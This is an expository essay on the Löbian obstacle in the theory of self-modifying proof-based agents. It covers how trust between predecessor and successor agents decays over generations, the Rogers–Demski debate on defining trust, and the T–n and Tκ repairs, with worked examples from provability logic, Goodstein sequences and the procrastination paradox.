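The predecessor cannot get rid of the box for one instruction at a time by showing that the successor will never find a proof that a bad instruction is safe. This is easiest to see when the task has no solution, as happens if the required product is changed from 12 to 13. No two whole numbers have a sum of 8 and a product of 13, and T can prove this. If T is consistent, a successor with this goal never finds a proof that it may change the registers, so it leaves them at 0. But the predecessor cannot prove that the successor will do nothing, even though it knows that the task has no solution.

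To see why, suppose that the successor has unlimited time and tries every possible proof. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if T were inconsistent, the successor would eventually find a proof that some bad instruction was safe and act on it. A proof that the successor does nothing would therefore also show that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Gödel's result is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

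If the successor has a time limit of, say, a million steps, the predecessor can also run those steps itself and see whether a bad proof turns up. But this again means checking actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out.

### Three successors with the same goal

The derivation fails at a claim about T, so changing T or the available proofs should change the verdict even if the goal stays the same. We can test this by giving the predecessor a stronger theory, T⁺, which consists of T and the soundness schema for T. If T is sound, so is T⁺. A predecessor that reasons in T⁺ can conclude that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it, but not from the fact that T⁺ proves it, because Löb's theorem also applies to T⁺.

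Suppose this predecessor considers an exact copy of itself, and the criterion requires a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The predecessor proves that the copy will act only on proofs in T⁺. To approve the copy, it would also have to prove that T⁺ is right about the registers. It cannot prove this, so it refuses the copy.

The predecessor now restricts the copy's proof search to the axioms of T and changes nothing else. The predecessor can prove that this copy acts only on proofs in T, and its own axioms include the soundness schema for T, so the derivation succeeds and it licenses the copy. The restricted copy will write 2 and 6, since the arithmetic needs only T. Every proof in T is also a proof in T⁺, so the exact copy could have justified anything the restricted one does. The restricted copy is a weaker reasoner that cannot, for instance, prove that T is consistent, and it would have to weaken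 any successor of its own in the same way.

In a third case, the predecessor keeps the exact copy, with all of T⁺, but does not yet connect it to the registers. The copy finds a proof that writing 2 and 6 leads to G and gives it to the predecessor. The predecessor checks every line, so it now has its own proof, and lets the copy carry out that one instruction. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the predecessor has the required proof of φ.

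Weaver described the same situation with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The machine knows that the assistant reasons in the same system, but it cannot act on a report that the assistant has proved the required sentence. It has to retrieve the proof and check it line by line. Weaver found it puzzling that the machine must do the whole check even though it already knows how the check will come out.

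In all three cases the successor has the same goal as its predecessor. Removing some of the exact copy's axioms or reading its proof does not affect its goal, so neither would have helped if the predecessor had refused the copy because of goal drift. The obstacle therefore concerns licensing. The predecessor can still license a successor whose goal has changed, such as the one that insists on 2 and 6 in that order, as long as that successor reasons in T.

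The obstacle can arise even for a single agent that builds no successor and whose goal never changes. In another of Weaver's examples, a machine proves that the required sentence has a proof, and may even have an algorithm that would generate it. But the proof is astronomically long, so the machine can't produce it. Under a strict criterion, the machine is not allowed to act, even though it has shown that it could prove the sentence given enough time.

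### What a refusal means

The predecessor can verify that its copy's design specifies G as the goal, but it cannot prove that the copy's reasoning about G is sound. Inspecting the goal more closely would not help, because the predecessor has already learned everything it can from the code.

The missing claim is general. The predecessor can approve each proof the successor hands over, but this does not let it approve all of them in advance. Weaver gave a mathematical example of this gap. A mechanical check can determine whether any particular number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, so a consistent system can prove, for each number separately, that it does not. The system can even prove that it can do this for every number. But it cannot prove the single statement that no number encodes such a proof, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

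A predecessor's failure to prove that its copy is safe is not evidence that the copy is dangerous, because every consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic fails at the same line, whether its axioms about the world are true or false. A predecessor with only true axioms about the world refuses to license its copy, and so does one with the false axiom that the instruction to write 3 stores a 2. An approval by this route would be more worrying, because the only theories containing Peano arithmetic that prove their own soundness are inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so the approval would show that the predecessor's proofs are worthless.

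Some refusals point to a real defect. An engineer who is confident in T can identify them by giving the predecessor the soundness schema for T as an extra assumption and repeating the derivation. If the successor reasons in T and has the right goal and design, the derivation now succeeds. If the successor aims only at a product of 12, the derivation shows only that the product will be 12, which 3 and 4 also satisfy, so the predecessor still cannot license it. If the successor writes its best guess when time runs out, the derivation fails even earlier, because that successor does not act only on proofs. A refusal that persists after the schema is added therefore has some other cause, often a fault in the successor's goal or design.

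A designer could also make the successor check its answer before it acts. A small routine would add and multiply the two numbers and let the successor write them only if the results are 8 and 12. The predecessor can then prove directly that anything the successor writes will satisfy G, however the successor came up with the numbers. This statement contains no box, so the predecessor needs no claim about soundness. A similar routine would work for the factors of a 600-digit number, since multiplying two candidates is easy.

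The obstacle applies when no such routine is available and the successor has to rely on the existence of a proof. This will often happen when an action has distant effects. The clearest example is building another reasoner, because the consequences depend on everything that reasoner will later prove and do. I see no short calculation that could check such an open-ended series of decisions the way one can check two numbers.

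### Is this the right definition of trust?

The logic of the obstacle is accepted, but its relevance is disputed. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers objected to the definition of trust behind it. Under that definition, an agent trusts another only if it can formally prove that the other's conclusions will be true, so it can trust only reasoners strictly weaker than itself. Rogers pointed out that an agent then cannot trust itself either. It has no proof that its own reasoning in T is sound, yet it acts on that reasoning all the time. Rogers thought the definition was a bad one because it rules out self-trust.

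Rogers traced the problem to the difference between symbols and what they stand for. A theory's symbols have no meaning until something connects them to the world, and the truth of its conclusions depends on that connection. A chess program whose rules omit castling will draw false conclusions about some positions, however carefully it applies those rules. Manipulating symbols cannot guarantee that the connection is right. Rogers saw this as a compressed version of Hume's problem of induction, the difficulty of justifying by logic alone our expectation that the future will resemble the past.

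Any agent that applies its reasoning to the world must therefore assume that the reasoning is sound. Rogers called this a metalogical belief, meaning a belief about the logic that is not one of its theorems. The belief covers proofs in T regardless of who finds them, so a predecessor that relies on its own proofs because it believes T is sound has the same reason to rely on its successor's. Rogers concluded that this removes the obstacle.

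Rogers also wanted the agent to be less than fully certain of this belief, test it, and change its logic or its interpretation of the symbols when a test fails. In the register example, one test on a spare machine would expose the false axiom about writing 3. The test would be equally good evidence for or against the predecessor's and the successor's proofs, because both agents use the same axiom. This seems to me the best support for Rogers's position, since an agent with such evidence has no reason to trust its own proofs more than its copy's.

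Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, replied in the comments that he could not see what the new belief would change in the agent. If the agent uses the belief as an axiom in its proofs, it now reasons in a stronger theory, like T⁺ above. It can trust agents that reason in T, but not agents that share the new belief, including a copy of itself. If the belief plays no part in the agent's decisions, the original derivation still fails at the same step.

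Demski also corrected Rogers's claim that adding the belief to the logic as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. He answered that the axiom "T is sound" is harmless if T is in fact sound. The inconsistency comes from adding an axiom stating that T and the axiom itself are together sound. Rogers accepted the correction.

Demski then proposed distinguishing what an agent acts on, its "aliefs", from what it explicitly endorses, its "beliefs". The predecessor acts on T because it uses any theorem of T that it has derived. To endorse T, it would have to state and defend the general claim that T's proofs are correct, which Löb's theorem prevents. Demski argued that an agent can rely on another agent only if it endorses whatever that agent acts on. An agent can therefore act on its own reasoning and still be unable to accept the same reasoning from another agent.

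Rogers mentioned police dramas in which a detective solves the case by methods his superiors consider invalid. Demski thought the example supported his own view, because the superiors would often reach the same conclusion in the detective's place but cannot accept it when they judge his methods from outside. Demski took trust to mean willingness to rely on another agent for a critical task. If a simple proof-based agent cannot trust itself in this sense, he saw that as a fault in the agent's design rather than a reason to redefine trust.

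Rogers replied that the mathematics was correct but that requiring an agent to endorse everything another agent acts on was too strong, and that it should be enough for the predecessor to act on the proofs the successor produces. Both agents could hold extra beliefs about how T relates to the world, as long as they accepted only proofs in T. The arrangement is symmetrical, so neither agent would have to be weaker than the other. Rogers treated it as a separate problem whether the successor will act on its proofs in a way the predecessor approves of. In the derivation above, the predecessor settles that by reading the code, before soundness comes up.

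Demski objected that a predecessor that keeps to proofs in T must also justify the decision to delegate by a proof in T, which brings back the missing step. If the predecessor may use more than T and the successor may not, the successor is the weaker reasoner after all. Rogers held that explaining why there was no problem solved it, much as showing that no dollar is missing solves the missing-dollar riddle. In a later comment, Demski conceded that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle on everyone, and noted that the 2013 draft claims only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present an obstacle. He said he still did not understand Rogers's approach.

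I think Rogers is right that Löb's theorem rules out proving soundness but not relying on it. A designer could build an agent that treats its successor's proofs as equal to its own, and the theorem does not show that this agent would come to harm. But Demski is right that such an agent has a different criterion of action. An agent that may act only on what it has proved will refuse to run its exact copy, however reasonable running it would be. Rogers did not write down a replacement criterion.

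Weaver considered the simplest replacement, which lets an agent act on a proof that a statement is provable as well as on a proof of the statement itself. This handles the assistant's report and the astronomically long proof, but Weaver found that it does not cover every case, because the agent might prove "either A is true, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half separately.

The successor presents a similar problem. From its design, the predecessor can prove that either the registers will stay at 0, or T proves that whatever the successor writes is safe. The predecessor usually cannot tell in advance which will happen, because that depends on whether the successor finds a solution. Both possibilities look acceptable to anyone who believes that T is sound, but the amended criterion still does not permit the predecessor to build the successor.

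## How trust runs out over generations while the goal stays the same

A predecessor that reasons in T⁺, which is T plus the soundness schema for T, can license a copy that reasons only in T. Repeating the construction gives a series of theories that starts with T+1, another name for T⁺. Each later theory T+(n+1) is T+n plus the soundness schema for T+n.

If T is sound, so is every later theory in the series. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) notes that someone who accepts T can naturally accept its soundness schema too. A designer who believes in T therefore has little reason to start an agent at T instead of T+3 or T+1000.

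### Three handovers from T+3

Let A₃ be an agent that reasons in T+3, and let A₂, A₁ and A₀ be agents of the same design that reason in T+2, T+1 and T. A₃ reads A₂'s code and proves that A₂ acts only on proofs in T+2. The soundness schema for T+2 is among A₃'s own axioms, so the derivation goes through:

> T+3 ⊢ for every b, if A₂ does b, then T+2 proves S(b)
>
> T+3 ⊢ for every b, if T+2 proves S(b), then S(b)
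>
> T+3 ⊢ for every b, if A₂ does b, then S(b)

Here b can be any action open to A₂, including building another agent. A₂ will build A₁ only if it has a proof in T+2 that doing so leads to G or ∅. A₃ already accepts such proofs, so it doesn't have to examine A₁.

A₂ licenses A₁ in the same way, and A₁ licenses A₀. But A₀ has no soundness schema for T, and by Löb's theorem it cannot license another agent that reasons in T. It cannot license an agent that reasons in T+1 either, because T+1 proves everything that T proves.

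| Agent | Goal | Theory | Highest level it can license |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃ | Sum 8, product 12 | T+3 | T+2 |
| A₂ | Sum 8, product 12 | T+2 | T+1 |
| A₁ | Sum 8, product 12 | T+1 | T |
| A₀ | Sum 8, product 12 | T | None |

Trust declines with each generation, much as telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, shorten each time a cell divides until the cell can no longer divide. This differs from the falling confidence that comes with repeated imperfect tests, because each predecessor can confirm that its successor has the same goal, and a complete proof supports each license.

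A small rewrite uses up as much trust as a large one. Suppose A₃ wants to make its proof search 1 percent faster. The faster program would still reason in T+3, so A₃ can't license it and has to restrict the new program to T+2. Proving that the new code will do exactly what the old code would have done doesn't help, because A₃ has no general proof that the old code's future actions lead to G or ∅ either. An agent that started at T+1000 and made one such improvement a day, losing a full level each time, would reach T in less than three years.

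### Why a larger start does not help

A designer might try to start above all the finite levels, which requires numbers beyond the finite ones. Ordinals label places in a line that can continue after an endless stretch. They begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first ordinal after all of these is ω (omega), followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. After all those comes ω·2, later ω·3, and after every ω·n comes ω². Much further along are ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and the first ordinal beyond all such towers is ε₀ (epsilon-zero).

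Every nonempty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, so a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. If one did, some ordinal in it would be the smallest, but the next ordinal in the sequence would be smaller.

No ordinal comes immediately before ω, so the first step down from ω has to land on a particular finite number. That number can be as large as one likes, but if it is 1,000,000, at most a million steps remain.

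The same thing happens to an agent that reasons in T+ω, the theory that contains the axioms of every T+n. The agent has the soundness schema for each finite level and can license a successor at any of them, but it cannot license one at T+ω. It also cannot postpone the choice by building a successor that may use any finite level. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every proof in T+ω is already a proof in some T+n, and that successor could use all of them.

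Agents that start even higher have more choices. An agent at T+(ω·3+5) in effect has two counters, set to 3 and 5. Each handover either lowers the second counter, or lowers the first and resets the second to any finite number. The agents can reset the second counter only three times, and after that it can only go down.

Logicians have studied such series of theories since Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions*, if all the axioms of T are true, a sufficiently strong theory can show that every later theory in the series is true as well. So the chain ends because each license has to go to a lower level, not because the higher theories are less reliable.

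Trust still runs out if each handover gives up less. A predecessor at T+1 could give its successor the soundness schema only for formulas up to some fixed complexity, which is roughly the number of alternations between "for every" and "there is". That successor could then pass on the schema for slightly simpler formulas. *Slow Reflection* (Freund, 2016) cites a classical result by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that, over PA, the schema for one level of complexity does not prove the schema for the next. Each smaller handover therefore still leaves the successor with a weaker theory. A₁ can plan any finite number of these handovers before the line reaches T, but it has to choose that number when it builds its first successor.

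### What the weaker agent cannot prove

The simplest theorem lost at each handover is about proofs. For example, A₃ can prove that T+2 is consistent, but A₂ cannot. The loss also affects ordinary statements about whole numbers, so it can matter even to an agent that works with registers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft illustrated this with Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein studied in a 1944 paper.

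The Goodstein sequence that starts from 4 begins by writing 4 in base 2 as 2². Replacing every 2 with a 3, including the exponent, and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. The next term comes from writing 26 in base 3, with any exponents of 3 or more also in base 3, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1. Later terms follow the same steps, with the base increasing by 1 each time.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
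|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 keeps growing for an extremely long time, but it also reaches 0, after a number of steps with more than 121 million digits. Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and the last column of the table shows why. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, since ω replaces the base either way, but subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Each step therefore lowers the ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever.

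PA can make this argument for any particular starting number, because the ordinals for that number all lie below some fixed ordinal smaller than ε₀, and Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA can justify induction up to any such ordinal. The general statement needs every ordinal below ε₀ at once. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, explains that Gentzen derived the consistency of PA from the absence of endless descents below ε₀, so PA cannot prove that such descents are absent. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved, in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, that PA cannot prove the general statement about Goodstein sequences either.

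Kirby and Paris also described a game with this property. A hydra is a branching tree, and at stage n Hercules chops off one of its heads. Unless the head grew directly from the root, the hydra then grows n copies of what is left of the damaged branch, from the node one step closer to the root. Hercules eventually wins no matter which heads he chops off, but PA cannot prove this.

The soundness schema supplies what PA lacks. PA can verify that Gentzen's method produces a proof for every starting number m, and the schema turns this into a statement about the sequences themselves:

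> PA ⊢ for every m, □(the sequence from m reaches 0)
>
> PA+1 ⊢ for every m, the sequence from m reaches 0

The difference is again a box. The schema has to apply to formulas with a variable such as m. Logicians call this version uniform reflection, and an agent needs it anyway to draw conclusions about every action b.

The 2013 draft marked this use of the schema as unchecked, but the result is standard. *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020) credits Kreisel and Lévy with showing that PA plus uniform reflection proves induction up to ε₀, which is all Goodstein's argument requires. Freund describes a related fact as well known: even the part of the schema that covers statements of the form "for every x there is a y" lets PA prove that a certain function has a value for every input, although the function grows too fast for PA to prove this alone.

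Sladek (2007), in *The Termite and the Tower*, describes Goodstein's theorem as a statement about finite numbers "that can only be proven by infinitary means". This fits the usual proof, but PA+1 has no axioms about infinite sets. It deals only with whole numbers and proofs coded as whole numbers, and it can represent the ordinals below ε₀ as finite strings of symbols.

### An action that only the stronger agent takes

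Suppose a visitor is going to type a number into a box. Before the visitor arrives, an agent can install a program that locks the box, works through the Goodstein sequence starting from that number, and unlocks the box when the sequence reaches 0. The agent earns $20 if the box locks and later opens, gets nothing if it doesn't install the program, and loses $1,000 if the box stays locked forever. The program runs on an imaginary machine with unlimited time and memory, because no real machine could finish even the sequence that starts from 4.

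Let T be PA with a few axioms about the box. A₁ reasons in T+1 and proves that every sequence reaches 0, so it installs the program. A₀ reasons in T and has no such proof, so it leaves the box alone and forgoes the $20.

If the visitor types the number first, A₀ can install the program too, whatever the number is, because T proves that the sequence for that number ends. But A₀ cannot commit itself before it knows the number. Building a successor requires the same kind of commitment, because the predecessor must approve the successor's actions before it knows what they will be.

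A₁ can prevent the loss if it anticipates it. It could install the program itself before it hands over, or give the successor Goodstein's theorem, θ, as an extra axiom. If T with θ proves φ, then T alone proves "if θ, then φ". A₁ accepts this implication by its soundness schema and has already proved θ, so it can conclude φ. The license is therefore justified, and the successor can install the program.

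A₁ can pass on any finite list of its theorems this way, but not everything it could prove, since a successor with all of that would be an exact copy. It has to guess which theorems its successor will need. Guessing is hardest when the successor is the better reasoner, which is also when handing over is most worthwhile.

### The end of the chain

At T, the agent can stop modifying itself. It then keeps its goal and can still write 2 and 6, because continuing to run does not require a license, but it also keeps its bugs and slow proof search. Moving to a new computer counts as building a successor, so an agent that cannot license its copy will last only as long as its hardware.

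A₀ can instead accept a weaker successor. If T is PA, the successor could use primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which restricts induction much more severely. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* cites Kreisel and Lévy's theorem that PRA plus its own uniform soundness schema is equivalent to PA. A₀ can therefore license an agent that reasons in PRA, and PRA is still strong enough to check that 2 and 6 have the right sum and product. But this successor has lost part of ordinary arithmetic, as well as statements about the soundness of other theories, and it faces the same problem when it wants to build its own successor.

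A₀ can still use programs whose answers a short routine can check, and doing so uses up no levels. However, these programs do not replace an agent that has to make open-ended decisions.

A₀ can neither license a copy of itself nor endorse itself. By reading its own source code, it can confirm that the program aims at a sum of 8 and a product of 12, but it cannot confirm that the program's future actions will lead to G or ∅.

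A₀ still acts on each proof it finds, but it can't justify a plan such as "read the instructions in the next room, then do whatever T proves to be safe", because the plan leaves a decision to its later self.

The effect would be much greater if a designer also applied the criterion of action to continuing to run. A₃ would then have to switch itself off or hand over to A₂. A₂ would face the same choice when it read its own code, and so would A₁. A₀ would have to switch itself off or hand over to something weaker still. The agents could use up every level without improving anything.

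### Whether lost ability is lost goal

One might object that the goal has not stayed the same. A₁ installs the program on the box and A₀ does not, although the payoffs are identical. If having a goal means tending to bring about certain outcomes, A₀ has less of that tendency. After enough handovers, an agent might be able to justify so little that it behaves like the empty program, which has no goal.

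The usual reply separates having a goal from being able to pursue it. A chess player with ten seconds left on the clock wants to win as much as before, but will find fewer good moves. One can test whether an agent has lost an ability or changed its goal by supplying the missing ability and seeing what the agent does. If A₀ receives Goodstein's theorem as an axiom, it installs the program, because the theorem restores the ability it had lost. A successor whose goal has the added condition "today is Tuesday" will still leave the box alone if it receives the theorem on a Wednesday, because the theorem doesn't remove that condition.

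This reply works if having the same goal means accepting the same outcomes or ranking gambles in the same order, because neither definition depends on what an agent can prove. It is weaker if a goal is whatever an agent's behavior reveals. An observer who only sees A₀ leave the box alone can't tell whether A₀ lacks a proof or doesn't want the box to open. To distinguish the two, the observer would have to define the goal to include what A₀ would do if it had the theorem.

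The reply also requires a design that separates the goal from the theory. A₀ acts only if T proves S(a), where S(a) expresses the goal and T determines how the agent reasons about it. A designer could instead make the goal itself "bring about an outcome that T+1 proves to be good". A successor that reasons with T would then either change the goal by replacing T+1 with T, or keep a goal that depends on a stronger standard of proof than its own.

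When a goal is about numbers, an agent's theory may help determine what the goal means. The goal for the box requires the sequence to reach 0 after a finite number of steps. Since PA does not prove the general statement, there are structures that satisfy every axiom of PA but contain extra "numbers" whose sequences never reach 0. PA+1 excludes these structures. If only the axioms give "number" its meaning, A₀'s goal is slightly less definite than A₁'s, even though the text is the same. If the word refers to the ordinary whole numbers for both agents, their goals are identical, and A₀ knows less about whether a given action will achieve its goal.

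Even then, the loss matters to a predecessor that maximizes expected dollars, because a successor that leaves the box alone forgoes $20 whether its reason is a missing theorem or a condition about Tuesdays.

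## What it takes for proof-based trust to continue indefinitely

The chain from T+3 ends because every predecessor needs a stronger theory than its successor. It seems unreasonable that an agent should have to give up part of its mathematics for a 1 percent faster proof search, and in a 2013 draft Yudkowsky and Herreshoff look for designs that avoid this loss. In their analysis, the Löbian obstacle depends on three principles together. An agent can escape it by giving up any one of them, but then loses something else.

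### Three principles and the cost of dropping each

The Vingean principle says that trust can't depend on predicting the successor's actions. The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve a successor with the same design as itself, including the theory it reasons in. Under the naturalistic principle, an agent judges building another agent by the same criterion as any other action, since loading a program into a computer is a physical change to the world, like writing a 2 into a register.

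An agent without the Vingean principle can work out its successor's behavior in advance. Game theorists solve small games such as tic-tac-toe this way, using backward induction, which finds the best choice at every possible last move and then works back to the opening. An agent that plans like this doesn't need to trust its successor's proofs, because it has already judged each action itself. But it must settle every later decision before it can make the first one. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed this problem in a 2015 technical report on what they called Vingean reflection, or reliable reasoning about smarter future versions of oneself. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, expected utility maximization, the usual framework for modeling rational agents, does not respect the Vingean principle.

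An agent that gives up the tiling principle accepts weaker successors and ends up with a finite chain like the one from T+3.

A designer can drop the naturalistic principle by giving the agent a separate criterion for self-modification. For example, the agent might accept any new version of itself that has an equivalent goal and acts only on proofs in T. An exact copy meets this criterion, and so does a copy with a faster proof search. The agent no longer has to prove that T's theorems are true, because the criterion doesn't refer to outcomes.

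Ignoring outcomes is risky. Suppose the agent moves its program to a second computer, where a wiring fault stores a 3 whenever a program writes a 2. The copy passes because it has the same goal and theory as the original. But its axioms about hardware are false on the new machine, and it loses $1,000. If the agent had been required to prove what running the copy would do to the registers, it would have had to consider the machine as well as the program.

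The designer must also decide which constructions count as self-modification. If the separate criterion covers only the agent's own memory, the agent can rewrite itself but still can't build an identical helper on another machine. The distinction is harder to draw for an agent that runs on many computers at once and regularly starts and stops parts of itself.

Many formal models build in a similar separation by placing the agent outside its environment. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) instead starts from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent's future versions are an ordinary part of the world. An agent in this model must justify even leaving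 its code unchanged, because that choice also determines which program runs next.

### Four tests for a repair

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two technical repairs that let a line of proof-based agents continue without a last member. It also describes four properties that a satisfactory solution should have, which can serve as tests:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust.** Every agent in the line can license another, so the line never has to stop.
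- **Reflectively coherent quantified belief.** The agent can hold one belief about all its successors, such as "for every n, successor number n is safe", and this belief agrees with its judgments about them one at a time.
- **Reflective trust.** The agent trusts the same reasoning that it uses itself, rather than reasoning in some other theory.
- **Naturalistic trust.** The agent trusts such reasoning wherever it finds it, for instance in a copy that somebody else built.

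The chain from T+3 fails the test of indefinitely tiling trust.

### T–n: a series without a last theory

Herreshoff's repair is a series of theories named T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on. An agent that reasons in T–0 builds a successor that reasons in T–1, which builds one that reasons in T–2. The number is how many handovers have already happened, so it can increase without limit. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, calls this design Marcello's Waterfall.

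Simply giving each theory the soundness schema for the next one does not work. If PA could prove that every theory in the series vouches for its neighbor, a variant of Löb's argument would make the whole series inconsistent. Herreshoff therefore attached a condition to each schema. The condition concerns ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, but PA cannot prove it. For any given number n, though, a calculation can determine whether n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. T–n consists of T and the following axiom for each formula φ:

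> If n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, then: if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ is true.

An agent at T–0 verifies that the number 0 doesn't code a contradiction. This gives the agent the soundness schema for T–1, so it can license its successor by the usual derivation. The successor then checks the number 1 and obtains the schema for T–2. If ZFC is consistent, every such check succeeds. But no agent can prove in advance that every check will succeed, since that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

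Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that the theories in Herreshoff's series are consistent but unsound. Each one proves that some later number codes a contradiction in ZFC. An agent at T–0 can reason that either 0 codes a contradiction or T–1 is sound, in which case anything T–1 proves about later numbers is true. An agent at T–1 can reason the same way about T–2. PA can show that if it has a proof that every theory in the series proves such a number exists, then every theory does prove it. By Löb's theorem, they all do.

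An agent at T–0 therefore believes that its line of successors will end. It expects that one of them will have a number that codes a contradiction and will be unable to approve a successor of its own. If ZFC is consistent, no such successor exists and the belief is false. The belief does not stop the agent from approving its next successor, because the next check has already succeeded.

The belief can still lose the agent money. Suppose the agent can install a program that locks a box, searches for a contradiction in ZFC and unlocks the box if it finds one. The payoffs are the same as in the Goodstein sequence example. The agent at T–0 can prove that the box will open, so it installs the program. If ZFC is consistent, the box stays locked and the agent loses the $1,000.

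### Tκ: an unknown number of safe steps

Fallenstein's repair uses a single theory for the whole line. Tκ contains a new symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the theory never specifies. Besides the axioms of PA, it contains an axiom of this form for each formula φ:

> If Tκ proves φ(κ), and κ > 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true.

So Tκ trusts its own theorems after lowering κ by one. Löb's theorem doesn't make this inconsistent because the trust is conditional. If φ is 0 = 1, which doesn't mention κ, the axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Tκ cannot prove κ > 0, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

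To use this theory, the agent needs a criterion that mentions κ. In the register example, let an action be safe for κ steps if the registers hold either zeros or a correct pair throughout the next κ steps. The agent takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action is safe for κ steps. Suppose it considers building an exact copy, which takes one step. It can reason as follows:

The copy does b only if Tκ proves "b is safe for κ steps". If κ > 0, then b is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the copy takes one safe step, so building it is safe for κ steps.

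If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, because every action is safe for zero steps. The predecessor can therefore license the copy, and the copy can license another by the same argument, without any agent having to move to a different theory.

Fallenstein showed that the axioms of Tκ are true whichever ordinary whole number κ stands for. An observer who accepts this can conclude that the line of agents is safe for any number of steps, however large. But the agents can conclude only that they are safe for κ steps. They reason as if their safety had a finite limit whose size they don't know.

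The repair helps much less when the goal has no time limit. Suppose a successor acts on a proof of "if κ > 5, then b leads to G or ∅", where κ does not appear in G. After lowering κ by one, the predecessor knows only that b leads to G or ∅ if κ > 6. Each earlier agent has to assume a larger κ than its successor does, which makes the chain finite again, so the design needs goals that it can divide into steps.

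### What the repairs achieve

| Test | T–n | Tκ |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely tiling trust | Passes | Passes, for goals stated in terms of κ |
| Reflectively coherent quantified belief | Fails: the agent trusts each next successor but believes that the line will end | Passes in part: the agent's belief covers the next κ steps, not all steps |
| Reflective trust | Fails: T–n trusts T–(n+1), not itself | Passes in part: Tκ trusts itself with κ lowered by one |
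| Naturalistic trust | Fails: the agent trusts only reasoners further down the series | Passes in part: the agent trusts a copy's future decisions, not its present one |

Reflective trust matters most if a designer requires an agent to meet the criterion of action before it continues to run. This rule could make the agents from A₃ down use up every level. An agent that uses T–n never runs out of successors under this rule, but it replaces itself every time it looks at its own code. An agent that uses Tκ can approve itself as it is. In the discussions behind *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Yudkowsky argued that even Tκ fails this test in spirit, because the agent trusts its later versions only because they are in the future. The passage of time lowers κ, whereas other designs would have to change the agent.

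The post describes two situations in which an agent needs naturalistic trust. In the first, the agent is short of memory. It proves a difficult theorem φ, writes the result in a notebook and discards the proof. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can conclude that T proves φ, but it can't infer φ from that, so it has to find the proof again. Weaver's proposal solves this problem by letting the agent act on "T proves φ" as if it were φ.

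In the second situation, the agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself that has just made the same decision. It could save time by doing what the copy did, since it can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe. Neither repair permits this. T–n lets the agent trust only successors whose theories are further down the series, and an exact copy reasons in the same theory as the agent. An agent that uses Tκ trusts the copy only about what happens after the next step, but it must decide what to do now. Weaver's proposal doesn't help either, because it needs a definite number of boxes, and the agent may be unable to determine that number by watching its copy.

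A commenter objected that agents perhaps shouldn't imitate their copies at all. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take action a. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that a is safe and takes it. But a could have been any action, because nobody checked it. The post's answer was to require that the copy had made the decision on its own, or at least that the chain of imitation began with an agent that had. A similar requirement is missing when agents rely on their future versions to do a task.

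### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares analyzed this case with a two-part design. A suggester, which the agent does not fully trust, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback. The fallback, which here is pressing the button, resembles the null outcome in the register example, except that it can be something useful.

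Let U stand for the expected utility of an action:

> U(press) = 1
>
> U(wait) = U(the agent's next action)

The suggester proposes waiting, so it must prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button. At the next step, the agent will either fall back on pressing, which has utility 1, or take an action that has been proved at least as good. If the agent may assume that its future proofs are correct, its next action has a utility of at least 1 either way, and so does waiting now. The verifier therefore accepts the proof, and the agent waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

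If the agent always waits, the second equation sets U(wait) equal to itself, which is true for any number, so the two equations don't tie the value of waiting to an actual press. Every version of the agent has the same goal and trusts the next version to achieve it, but the goal is never reached.

The assumption that future proofs are correct is again the soundness schema. An agent that reasons in ZFC without this schema cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the Löbian obstacle can be seen as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A finite chain of agents also gets the button pressed. A₃, A₂ and A₁ may each leave the task to the next agent, but A₀ has to press the button because it cannot license another agent like itself.

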